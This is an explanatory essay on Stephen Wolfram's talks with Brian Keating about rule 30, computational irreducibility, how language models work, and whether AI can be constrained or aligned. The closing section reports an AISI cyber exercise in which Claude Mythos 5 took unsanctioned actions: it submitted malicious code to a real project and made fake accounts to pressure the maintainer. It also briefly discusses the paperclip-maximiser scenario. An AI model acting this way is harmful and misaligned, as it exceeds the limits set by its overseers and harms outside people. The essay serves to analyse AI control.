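# Brian Keating's conversations with Stephen Wolfram on ChatGPT and computational AI

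## The episodes and the ideas they assume

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software maker, earned a doctorate in theoretical physics from the California Institute of Technology at 20. He later founded Wolfram Research and created the mathematical software Mathematica and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. Brian Keating, a cosmologist at the University of California San Diego, hosts the podcast INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE, and Wolfram has been a guest several times since 2020. Their early conversations were mostly about physics. In the latest one on record, they discuss artificial intelligence at some length, including large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT. These neural networks learn from text to predict what comes next.

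Wolfram's views on AI grew out of his work in the 1980s on very simple programs. He uses terms from that work freely, and much of what he tells Keating about AI is hard to follow or judge without knowing them.

### The appearances

| Date | Episode | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | #41 | The Wolfram Physics Project, his search for a fundamental theory of physics |
| Original date unknown | #357 (reissue) | Debate with Eric Weinstein, a mathematician with a rival theory of physics |
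| 19 January 2024 | #388 | The second law of thermodynamics |
| December 2024 | #468 | The nature of time |
| 4 August 2025 | #506 | Minds, LLMs and free will |

The exact dates come from the Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews*, a list kept by Wolfram's organisation. The podcast feed gives a slightly later date, 6 August, for *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2025), the most recent of the five. Wolfram's list has no Keating episode from 2023, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the list also omits the December 2024 episode and the Weinstein debate. The debate's original date is missing from the record, and the episode number shows only that Keating reissued it before January 2024. No record of a 2026 appearance was found.

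Keating and Wolfram discussed AI from the start. The April 2020 episode had a segment of about six minutes on AI as the first alien intelligence. The fullest record of what Wolfram has told Keating about LLMs is the transcript of the August 2025 episode of Into the Impossible, *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* The transcript has obvious mishearings, such as "really AD" for "ruliad", so its exact wording may not be reliable.

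In that episode Keating mentions Wolfram's short book *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (2023) and says the two of them discussed it "last year". That would mean one of the two 2024 episodes, but neither is a good fit. The show notes for the January 2024 episode of Into the Impossible, *Did Stephen Wolfram Finally Prove the Second Law of Thermodynamics?*, list chapters on time, temperature, dark matter and black holes, but none on ChatGPT. The subject could have come up in the eleven minutes of audience questions, or in the opening chapter about a book cover. Keating describes the later episode as being about the ruliad, time and the second law. He may also have had the year wrong. No record of the discussion has turned up, so what Wolfram told Keating about the book is unknown.

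### Rule 30 and rule 90

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change step by step, each according to a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, every cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. Each rule is named by reading its eight results as a binary number. The results for rule 30 are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

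Rule 30 also has a compact formula:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The three cells above the middle cell of the fourth row are 1, 0 and 0, from left to right. The OR of the last two is 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1, so the middle cell is black. Anyone can work out more cells this way with a pencil. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks like a series of coin tosses as far as anyone has followed it. The obvious way to find the colour of its millionth cell is to compute the rows above it, and nobody knows a substantially shorter method.

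Rule 90 has almost the same formula, left XOR right, and its first rows from one black cell are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. But Rule 90 has a shortcut. XOR is addition in which 1 + 1 makes 0, so each new cell is 1 if the sum of the two cells diagonally above it is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each number inside Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so the cell *k* places from the centre in row *n* (counting the starting row as 0) is the parity of the binomial coefficient C(*n*, (*n* + *k*)/2). When *n* + *k* is odd, the cell is white.

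The binomial coefficient C(*n*, *m*) is odd exactly when every power of 2 in the binary form of *m* also occurs in that of *n*. This rule gives the colour of any cell in row 100 without computing the 99 rows in between. The cell 28 places left of centre has the coefficient C(100, 36). Since 100 is 64 + 32 + 4 and 36 is 32 + 4, the coefficient is odd and the cell is black. The cell two places to its right has the coefficient C(100, 37). Since 37 is 32 + 4 + 1 and the sum for 100 does not include 1, the coefficient is even and the cell is white.

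The difference comes from the OR. Under rule 90, the pattern from two black cells is the XOR of the patterns that each would make alone, so a complicated starting row can be split into simple ones. OR contains the product of its two inputs as well as their sum, so XORing the separate patterns no longer gives the combined one.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when its outcome cannot be found with substantially less work than running it step by step. Rule 30 appears to be irreducible, while rule 90 is not. In August 2025 he told Keating that this idea breaks with an assumption scientists had made since Galileo and Newton, that whoever knows the rules can jump ahead to the answer. To find out what an irreducible process does after a billion steps, one has to run more or less a billion steps. He bases his account of free will on the same idea.

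Keating suggested the weather as a comparison, and Wolfram called it a complicated case. One complication is that weather forecasts also fail because no one can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow. Rule 30 is hard to predict even though its starting row is known exactly, a single black cell, and the rule fits on one line.

### What the Rule 30 prizes ask

That rule 30 is irreducible is a conjecture. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column:

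1. Does it always remain non-periodic? It does not start repeating in the first billion steps.
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 of one colour and 499,974,962 of the other.
3. Does finding the *n*th cell take an amount of work at least proportional to *n*? Running the rule directly takes work proportional to *n*².

The *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project working on the problem, listed all three as open in October 2026. No award has been reported since.

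The question about work is the one closest to irreducibility. A repeating column would have a shortcut: divide *n* by the length of the cycle and look up the remainder. But a column that never repeats may have one too. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, never becomes periodic and has equal proportions of 0s and 1s, yet its *n*th term depends only on whether the binary form of *n* has an odd or even number of 1s. So someone could win the first two prizes without settling whether the column is irreducible. Even a proof that the work must grow in proportion to *n* would not rule out a method far faster than the direct one, which takes work proportional to *n*².

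Erica Jen made limited progress in 1986 by showing that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. As Wolfram explains it, her proof applies the rule sideways. Given two neighbouring columns, the formula determines the column to their left, then the next one, and so on. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would have to repeat too, which does not fit a pattern that grew from one cell. The proof does not settle the prize question because it needs two columns and the question is about a single column.

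Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no single column can settle permanently on one colour, for any start with a finite number of black cells. If the centre column stayed white forever, the cells to its right would determine those to its left, and unless the whole row were white, the left side would contain infinitely many black cells, which a finite start does not have. Rule 90 differs here too, because a white centre cell with one black cell on each side stays white forever. Condrey's theorem excludes only repetition with a period of one step, so a column might still end up alternating between black and white or repeating a longer cycle.

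Other recent work rules out some easy answers but doesn't settle the general question. A machine with only two internal states can generate the Thue–Morse sequence by reading the binary digits of *n*. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of the rule 30 column to show that a comparable machine for that column, reading the digits from the lowest upwards, would need at least 8,191 states. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) addresses the balance of colours. It shows that if an independent coin toss sets each starting cell, every later cell is black with probability one half. This result doesn't cover the prize question, which is about starting from a single black cell. Das (2022) announced a solution to the periodicity question in *Rule 30*, but Condrey still treats the question as open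 four years later.

How much should one make of four decades without a shortcut? It is some evidence that none exists. Wolfram himself supplies a reason for care. Until the 1990s people assumed that computing a distant digit of pi meant computing all the digits before it, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way around that. (Plouffe's method still takes work at least proportional to *n*, so a pi version of the third prize question would survive it.)

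### Pockets of reducibility

Parts of Rule 30's pattern are predictable. In the rows above, starting with 111, the second cell from the right goes 1, 0, 1, 0. In the formula, the OR equals 1 for this cell because the cell directly above it is the black one at the edge of the previous row. XOR with 1 then reverses the colour of the cell above and to the left, which is the previous row's second cell from the right. The second cell from the right therefore flips at every step, so it is white in every even-numbered row, including row one billion.

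A pocket of reducibility, in Wolfram's term, is a feature of an otherwise irreducible process that can be predicted by a shortcut. Rule 30 has many of them. Along any diagonal line of cells parallel to the right edge, the colours repeat with a period that is always a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The trouble is that the periods grow fast. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives a period of 4,194,304 rows for the 54th diagonal, and the centre column moves one diagonal deeper with every step.

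The phrase does not occur in the August 2025 conversation, but Wolfram gave Keating an everyday example of the idea. Air consists of a vast number of molecules bouncing around, but a person who waves a hand through it notices only the flow. He thinks physics consists largely of features like that flow, which suit human senses and minds. He made a similar point about Newton, whose methods worked for the motion of solid bodies but would have failed on turbulent fluids. So even if a system as a whole is irreducible, a person or an AI program may still be able to predict the part of it that people care about.

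### Equivalence and the ruliad

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common, despite the missing proof for rule 30, and his reasoning starts from universal computation. A universal machine can, with the right program, carry out any computation that any other machine can. Without the discovery of such machines, he told Keating, one might have thought that algebra and geometry needed different machines. He also used universality to answer an objection he had raised himself, that describing nature as computation may be only a habit of the computer age, as describing it with algebra was a habit of Newton's age. He replied that once we reach universality, there is no more fundamental kind of rule to find. That is a fair point about rules, but universality cannot establish whether nature runs on rules of that sort.

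Wolfram goes further with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally capable of computation. On this view, some cellular automata with one-line rules can compute anything that a brain or a supercomputer can. His best-known evidence concerns a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with only two internal states and three symbols. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether this machine was universal. Stephen Wolfram, LLC's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* records that Alex Smith, a 20-year-old from Birmingham in England, proved that it is. The proof shows how little machinery universality needs, but it covers only one of the systems the principle describes, and "not obviously simple" has no exact definition.

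Wolfram argues from equivalence to irreducibility. A predictor would have to be more powerful than a system to jump ahead of it. If simple rules are as capable as human minds, computers and mathematics, no predictor has that advantage, and the best anyone can do is keep pace with the system.

Equivalence does not by itself imply irreducibility, because equivalence is about what a system can compute given enough time, while irreducibility is about how quickly someone else could get the same result. Two universal machines may differ greatly in speed, and a universal machine may be running a trivial program with an easily predicted result. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations allow no large speed-up, but it does not establish whether rule 30 or a given AI is one of them.

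The ruliad, Wolfram's name for the combined result of running all possible computational rules, is the most ambitious of these ideas, but the discussion of AI depends on it least. He told Keating that only one such object can exist, and that it exists as necessarily as one plus one equals two, so no one had to choose it. In his account, each observer samples a tiny part of it, much as people on Earth see the night sky from one place in one galaxy. He is "pretty sure" that this is the fundamental theory of physics.

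Because the ruliad contains every possible rule, though, its existence alone does not favour one set of physical laws over another. Predictions have to come from an account of what observers are like and why they see what they see. Wolfram conceded to Keating that he has not yet worked out how far observers like us are inevitable in the ruliad. When he discusses AI, he uses the ruliad mostly as a map on which human minds are close together and other possible minds are further away. His argument about whether people can predict what an AI will do relies only on irreducibility.

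## How Wolfram explains language models

Wolfram told Keating fairly little about how LLMs work because he had already explained it at length in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* He posted it on his website in February 2023, and Wolfram Media published it as a 112-page book the same year. ChatGPT then ran on a version of GPT-3, a neural network made by OpenAI, so the model sizes below are those of GPT-3 unless marked otherwise. Today's models differ in size and training, but essentially all of them still use the same basic design, the transformer, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

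### From text to the next token

An LLM continues a text with something a person might plausibly have written. The obvious method would be to count which words have followed the same words before. Wolfram shows why this fails. English has about 40,000 common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, while the web and digitised books hold only a few hundred billion words. Most sequences of any length have never occurred, so a model has to estimate their probabilities. ChatGPT does this in five steps:

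1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "ing". There are about 50,000 different tokens, and only about 3,000 of them are whole words.
2. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "alligator" and "crocodile".
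3. The embeddings pass through 96 attention blocks, one after another. Each block mixes in information from earlier tokens and then processes the result with ordinary layers of artificial neurons.
4. From the final embedding of the last token, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token.
5. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process starts again.

Wolfram describes attention only in outline, but the formula is short. Each block contains 96 attention heads. For every token, a head calculates three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far:

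score = (query · key) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. To turn the scores into weights, the head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values, so the first token contributes the most in this example. In this way, the output for a verb can include information from a noun many words earlier.

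Wolfram's example of the fourth step is the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". He used the smaller GPT-2 because it runs on a desktop computer. The magazine Science Focus reprints the five most likely next words: "learn" (4.5%), "predict" (3.5%), "make" (3.2%), "understand" (3.1%) and "do" (2.9%). Together they account for only 17.2% of the probability, so the rest is spread over many other words.

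Always taking the most likely token works badly. When Wolfram tried it with GPT-2, the text soon became confused and repetitive. Some randomness helps, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature *T*, software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.8, which Wolfram gives as the best value for essays, "learn" goes from 1.55 times as likely as "do" to 1.73 times. Close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Wolfram stresses that 0.8 has no theoretical basis and that people found it worked in practice.

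Within a single pass, numbers move through the layers in one direction, and each neuron computes its output once. Repetition comes from the fifth step, which Wolfram calls an "outer loop" and which is the only way for a result from the last layer to get back to the first. Each repetition sends back less than 16 bits, enough to identify one token out of 50,000.

The network's behaviour depends on 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its neurons affect each other. OpenAI trained them on a few hundred billion words by hiding the end of a passage, comparing the network's prediction with the real continuation, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. People then rated the model's answers, another network learned to predict their ratings, and further training pushed the model towards answers that this second network rated highly.

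### Parentheses and the structure of language

To see how a transformer learns grammar, Wolfram trained small ones on a language with only two symbols, "(" and ")". A sequence is correct if every parenthesis has a partner. A network with one attention block learned little. One with two blocks and about 400,000 weights did well on short sequences after about ten million examples, but it failed on longer ones. In one case, it gave a 15% probability to another closing parenthesis when all the parentheses were already closed. ChatGPT also had trouble with long sequences at the time.

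Wolfram says such networks are "too computationally shallow" to count reliably, but the trouble was probably with precision or with the solution that training found, since the network was in principle deep enough. To predict the next symbol, it only needs to know whether any parenthesis is still open. A single attention head could work that out by counting each "(" as +1 and each ")" as −1 and taking the average, which is zero when every parenthesis is closed and positive otherwise. But one open parenthesis among *n* symbols gives an average of only 1/*n*, which is harder to tell from zero as the sequence gets longer.

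English is easier to continue correctly than the parenthesis language, because nearby words give good hints about what can come next. Wolfram concludes from ChatGPT's success with English that language must have a simpler structure than people thought, and that training has found this structure without anyone spelling it out. Part of the structure is ordinary grammar. But "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" is grammatical and meaningless, so he expects that there is also a "semantic grammar", with rules about which concepts fit together (objects can move, for example). He hopes to write these rules explicitly in a computational language.

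ChatGPT's success shows that language has regularities a network can learn, but it is weaker evidence that the rules are simple. Wolfram himself estimates that the network needs almost one weight for each word of its training text, which is very little compression. He thinks a far more compact description exists, but he hasn't found one. He traced how the embeddings changed as GPT-2 continued a text, hoping to see something like laws of motion, but he called the result "a mess".

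### What he told Keating

In the August 2025 episode of Into the Impossible, Wolfram described neural nets as "a cartoon version" of what happens in the brain. Until recently, he said, nobody knew that the cartoon was good enough to do human-like things. Since LLMs are "built in our image", he expects them to be good at many of the things people are good at and to have some of the same limits. Hardly anyone can run a complicated program in their head, and he said an LLM can't either.

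Keating agreed, and added that LLMs have trouble counting the Rs in "strawberry". Wolfram replied that LLMs, like people, do "broad but shallow computation". By this he means that they draw on a great deal of knowledge but perform few steps that depend on the result of the step before. He contrasted this with the "towers of computation" that ordinary computers can build.

The strawberry example doesn't illustrate this very well, because counting three Rs takes hardly any steps. The mistake more likely comes from how software splits text into tokens. The network receives numbers that stand for chunks of the word instead of its letters, so it has to have learned how each chunk is spelled. If the model first writes the word out letter by letter, each letter becomes a separate token and the count is much easier.

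### Depth, written steps and tools

GPT-3's proportions are better evidence for Wolfram's description, "broad but shallow," which is accurate for a single token. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion weights to produce one token, but the longest path from input to output has only about 400 layers.

Computer scientists have defined the limit more exactly. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) considers a transformer that has to answer immediately. Earlier work had shown that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can take majority votes, which allows the circuits to count. Under standard conjectures, this limit rules out some tasks that a patient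 person would find easy, such as tracking the order of five cups as someone swaps them repeatedly, or finding out whether a route exists between two stations on a network of one-way lines. Consistent with this, GPT-4 did worse in practical tests on problems with longer chains of dependent steps.

These results concern inputs of unlimited length, so a real network can do more than they might suggest. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can solve the route problem with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. This works because each round doubles the length of the routes found, from one stop to two, then four, then eight, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 stops. Adding width instead of layers would probably require an impractically wide network. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for rule 30.

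A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of a slightly generalised design can carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. For the cups, the number of written steps need only grow in proportion to the number of swaps. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for networks with limited numerical precision, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that, for some problems related to finding routes, one long chain of thought can be as effective as exponentially many short ones.

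Rule 30 is a good test of whether an LLM can run a program. A model can easily work out a new cell from the three above it in a single pass, so by writing out one row after another, it can run the rule for as long as it has room for the text. This is a poor way to run it, though. The first 100 rows contain 10,000 cells, not counting the white cells on either side, and a model that gets each one right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. The model also still performs every step, so it doesn't avoid computational irreducibility.

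Wolfram is right about a single pass, but his claim is too strong for LLMs as people now use them. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that most modern models use intermediate steps of this kind, and companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains of them before answering. Wolfram was still making the claim after such models had become common, saying in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) that neither people nor LLMs "manage to run code in their brains". He could reply that a person who works out rule 30 with pencil and paper isn't doing it in their head, and that a model's written steps serve the same purpose as the paper. That is fair, but it makes the claim much narrower, because an LLM can write those steps without any outside software.

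Wolfram mentioned the outer loop in his 2023 essay but gave it little weight. He argued that the more a system can compute, the harder it is to train. Chain of thought makes this trade-off less severe because training has to produce a network that is good only at individual steps and at choosing the next one, and the loop repeats these steps to carry out long computations. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training might have failed to find them. The long mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are strong evidence that training often succeeds.

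Wolfram's remedy is to let the model call a tool. The model writes a program or query as text, other software runs it and inserts the result, and the model continues from there. He suggested using Wolfram|Alpha this way in January 2023, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, and later announced a plugin in *ChatGPT Gets Its "Wolfram Superpowers"!*. By October 2025 he was describing his company's technology as the best thing for an LLM to call "by a rather large margin". He argues that this is because Wolfram Language can represent the real things LLMs talk about, such as cities and molecules. He has a commercial interest in this claim, because Wolfram Research sells the language and products that connect AI systems to it.

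The general advice is sound, because a computer can produce 100 rows of rule 30 almost instantly and without random errors. But any general-purpose programming language can do the same, as Wolfram's own point about universal machines implies. The advantage of his language would have to come from its built-in knowledge and convenience, and measuring that advantage would require comparing it with other tools.

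### The "average" of what people have written

Wolfram also told Keating that today's AIs learned "kind of the average of what humans have said" from about a trillion words of human writing. He could imagine an "awkward AI" that looked for unexpected and controversial ideas instead, but said nobody currently sets AIs up that way.

Taken literally, this is wrong even for a model that has only learned to predict text, because such a model learns a range of possible continuations and how likely each one is. GPT-2, for example, kept both "learn" and "predict" as options, and the two words have no average. The probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so a technical physics question makes physicists' language more likely than the general public's. The remark is fairer as a description of a model's default style, since temperatures below 1 favour the most common continuations and a vague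 request does little to make others more likely.

Training by reinforcement changes the picture more. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Its ideal result has a simple formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. The odds of a correct answer are then multiplied by *e*⁴, or about 55, which raises the success rate to about 86%. A program can check a calculation or test code, so no person needs to have written the solution.

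The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an answer that started at zero stays at zero, and extremely unlikely answers rarely come up in training. A model can still combine familiar steps into a chain that nobody has written before. Wolfram told Keating that computation is one way to go beyond the average, because it is easy to compute something that no one has ever computed.

His remark holds up best for essays, advice and opinions, where no program can check the answer. The reward for these often comes from human ratings, or from a network that predicts them, which can push a model towards what most raters like.

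## Whether an AI can be constrained or aligned

Wolfram's argument about controlling AI grew out of a question about people. In the August 2025 episode of Into the Impossible, Keating asked him whether free will is an illusion. He said many of his guests think so, and named Robert Sapolsky, Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett, Sam Harris and Sabine Hossenfelder, although he has never met anyone who acts as if they had no free will. (Dennett doesn't belong on this list. He argued for decades that free will is compatible with determinism, which puts him closer to Wolfram than to Harris.)

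### Free will as unpredictability

In Wolfram's sense, a system has free will if nobody can find out what it will do with less work than letting it act. Even a system with fixed rules can meet this condition if its behaviour is computationally irreducible. A moth that keeps flying at a window seems to have no free will, he said, because it looks as if it is following a very simple program. He concluded that people have the perception of free will and "in a sense, the reality" of it.

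This is weaker than what most people mean by free will. Rule 30 appears to meet the condition, but nobody holds it responsible for what it does. Sceptics such as Harris deny that a person could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances. Wolfram's account doesn't contradict them, because the same rules with the same starting point always give the same result. His account explains why people cannot foresee their own choices, and a sceptic can accept that explanation.

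Irreducibility limits how few steps a prediction can take, but a faster machine can perform the same steps sooner. Unlike a person, an AI can be copied, so engineers can give a copy the same inputs and random numbers and see what it does before the original acts. Letting an AI act to find out what it will do may therefore mean running a copy where it can do no harm.

### The argument and its premises

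Wolfram told Keating that free will becomes "a very practical issue for AIs". His argument has four steps:

1. A highly useful AI does arbitrary computation.
2. Such computation is irreducible.
3. People can therefore find out what the AI will do only by running it.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee in advance that it will do only the right things.

Wolfram concluded that society has to choose between capable AIs that sometimes do surprising and unwanted things and predictable AIs that do less. He had said much the same in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), where he said that if people tie an AI down until they can predict everything it does, it "can't do very much". Keating did not contest the central argument. He replied that AI raises ethical questions few people would have dreamed of, such as whether we will turn AIs off or cause them pain, and moved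 on.

The first premise fits some systems better than others. Wolfram's *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) explains that a single pass through a neural network is too shallow to be irreducible. Wolfram suspected that ChatGPT could formally do any computation by rereading its own output, but thought that in practice it did almost nothing deep. So by his own account, the argument mostly did not apply to the chatbots of 2023. It does apply to models that write long chains of steps, or write programs and run them. The podcaster Joe Walker's *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm* records that Wolfram was about to let ChatGPT run code on his own computer when he realised that the code could log into his accounts and send emails.

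The second premise is flawed because a system that can perform irreducible computations may not be performing one. An AI agent that can run rule 30 may instead be sorting lists of names, and anyone can predict that each list will end up in alphabetical order. No one has proved that the computations of a particular AI are irreducible either, but the lack of proof matters little in practice, because nobody knows how to work out a model's long answer without running the model or a copy of it.

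The third step is true of exact behaviour but false of many general features. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a forum thread about the Walker interview, one commenter points out that people in engineering and social science estimate the expected results of different choices even though countless variables affect everything. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which drivers will crash next year. This reply counters the claim that unpredictable systems can't be estimated at all, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, which is the subject of the fourth step.

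### Guarantees without prediction

To guarantee one property of a system, nobody needs to predict everything the system does. Rule 30 itself is an example. Its formula, left XOR (centre OR right), gives the colours just outside the pattern:

- **Just beyond the right edge**, the three cells above are 1, 0, 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1. The new cell is black.
- **Just beyond the left edge**, they are 0, 0, 1, and 0 XOR 1 is 1. The new cell is black.
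- **Further out**, they are 0, 0, 0, and the new cell is white.

Each edge therefore moves outwards by exactly one cell per step, whatever happens in between, so after *n* steps the pattern is 2*n* + 1 cells wide. An alarm attached to a cell a million places from the centre would first go off at exactly step 1,000,000. The proof takes only three lines, even though the colours in the middle look random.

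In his 2023 essay, Wolfram accepts that people can be sure of some features of an irreducible system, such as "The leftmost cell will always be black". But he thinks no one could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word. The disagreement is therefore about whether the properties people care about, such as "never harms anyone", are more like rule 30's edges or its centre column, and irreducibility alone doesn't settle that. It is easy to ask whether black and white are equally common in the centre column, but nobody has been able to answer the question.

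The choice between capable and predictable AIs also leaves out a common third option, which is to limit what a program can do to the world without limiting its computation. Few people could predict the next move of a strong chess program without running it, but every move is legal because other software rejects illegal ones. Wolfram discussed this kind of limit with Walker. He said he could forbid the AI to modify any file, but then it couldn't do many things he would find useful. That loss is real, but it comes from the missing permission, since an AI that cannot change files can still do arbitrary computation.

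Limits on actions work best when software can recognise a forbidden action. A filter can block the deletion of a file, but it has no exact test for whether a paragraph of advice will mislead its reader. The limits also have to be in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's cybersecurity tests that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

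### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, supports Wolfram better than irreducibility does. Under the theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the command DELETE. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P silently and then outputs DELETE. The new program outputs DELETE only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist. The same argument applies to any definition of harm based on a program's output.

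Rice's theorem, however, rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program. A developer needs a guarantee about just one program, and many individual programs have simple proofs of safety. A developer can also use a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output. Such a model always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. To get a guarantee, someone would have to find a pocket of reducibility, a structure in the model that covers huge numbers of inputs at once. Nobody has proved that large neural networks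 lack such structure, but training doesn't aim to produce it, whereas programmers usually write software so that other people can reason about it.

### Whose principles

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Walker suggested to Wolfram that computational irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed, but his reasons had little to do with irreducibility. He said that AIs that behave as people do will copy people's faults. The alternative is for AIs to behave as people aspire to, but aspirations differ between individuals and cultures, so someone has to decide whose count, and mathematics provides no way to make that decision.

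That is a strong argument against one perfect definition of alignment, and it would hold even if every AI were fully predictable. Irreducibility doesn't prevent exact definitions. For example, rule 30 appears to be irreducible, but "the centre column never repeats" is an exact statement about it.

Wolfram also told Walker that ethics doesn't divide into separate problems as science does. To choose properly between killing three giraffes and eighteen llamas, he said, you would have to consider the beliefs of people who live with giraffes, the supply chain for llama wool, and so on without end. His practical suggestion was to let people pick from a menu of about two hundred principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner". He still expected trouble, and imagined protesters a few years later with placards against principle 34.

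The forum thread contains two good objections. One commenter says these thoughts are sensible but cover only half of alignment, since someone still has to make the AI stick to the chosen principles. Another says the menu is the kind of framework that Wolfram had just said would fail. Wolfram could answer that he offers it as a starting point for debate and never promised it would be enough. A third commenter suggests starting with rights and property, which already settle many everyday questions about what people may do to each other, and with security systems that give each program access only to particular things.

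A much narrower idea of alignment is enough for many purposes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have set for it (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). This leaves open who should set the limits, but someone who uses an AI to test their own network doesn't need a complete theory of ethics to forbid attacks on other people's systems.

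Wolfram's 2023 essay also warns that AIs that run everything by a fixed constitution would have no way to recognise a bad result as a bug, whereas human legal systems can deal with unforeseen cases by adding laws and precedents. This is a good reason for people to keep the power to change the rules, but it doesn't show that they cannot keep it.

While discussing immortality with Keating, Wolfram mentioned the example of an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole surface of the planet into a paperclip factory. He compared it to tumour cells, which can live indefinitely in a laboratory without this being "a good life". The AI's goal is exact and the outcome is easy to foresee, so the danger doesn't come from irreducibility, and neither exact goals nor predictability are enough to make an AI safe.

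### Proofs and tests

Work on formal proofs from late 2026 bears on how much people can know in advance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points and any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tested them one by one.

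The AI that wrote the proofs didn't have to be predictable. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the AI try again. This is a direct counterexample to Wolfram's choice, since people get a reliable result from a capable AI without knowing what it will do. The method works because "exits without crashing" has an exact meaning, at least within the model of the processor and operating system that the proofs assume. But the proofs are about ordinary software and don't guarantee anything about Claude's own behaviour.

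In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

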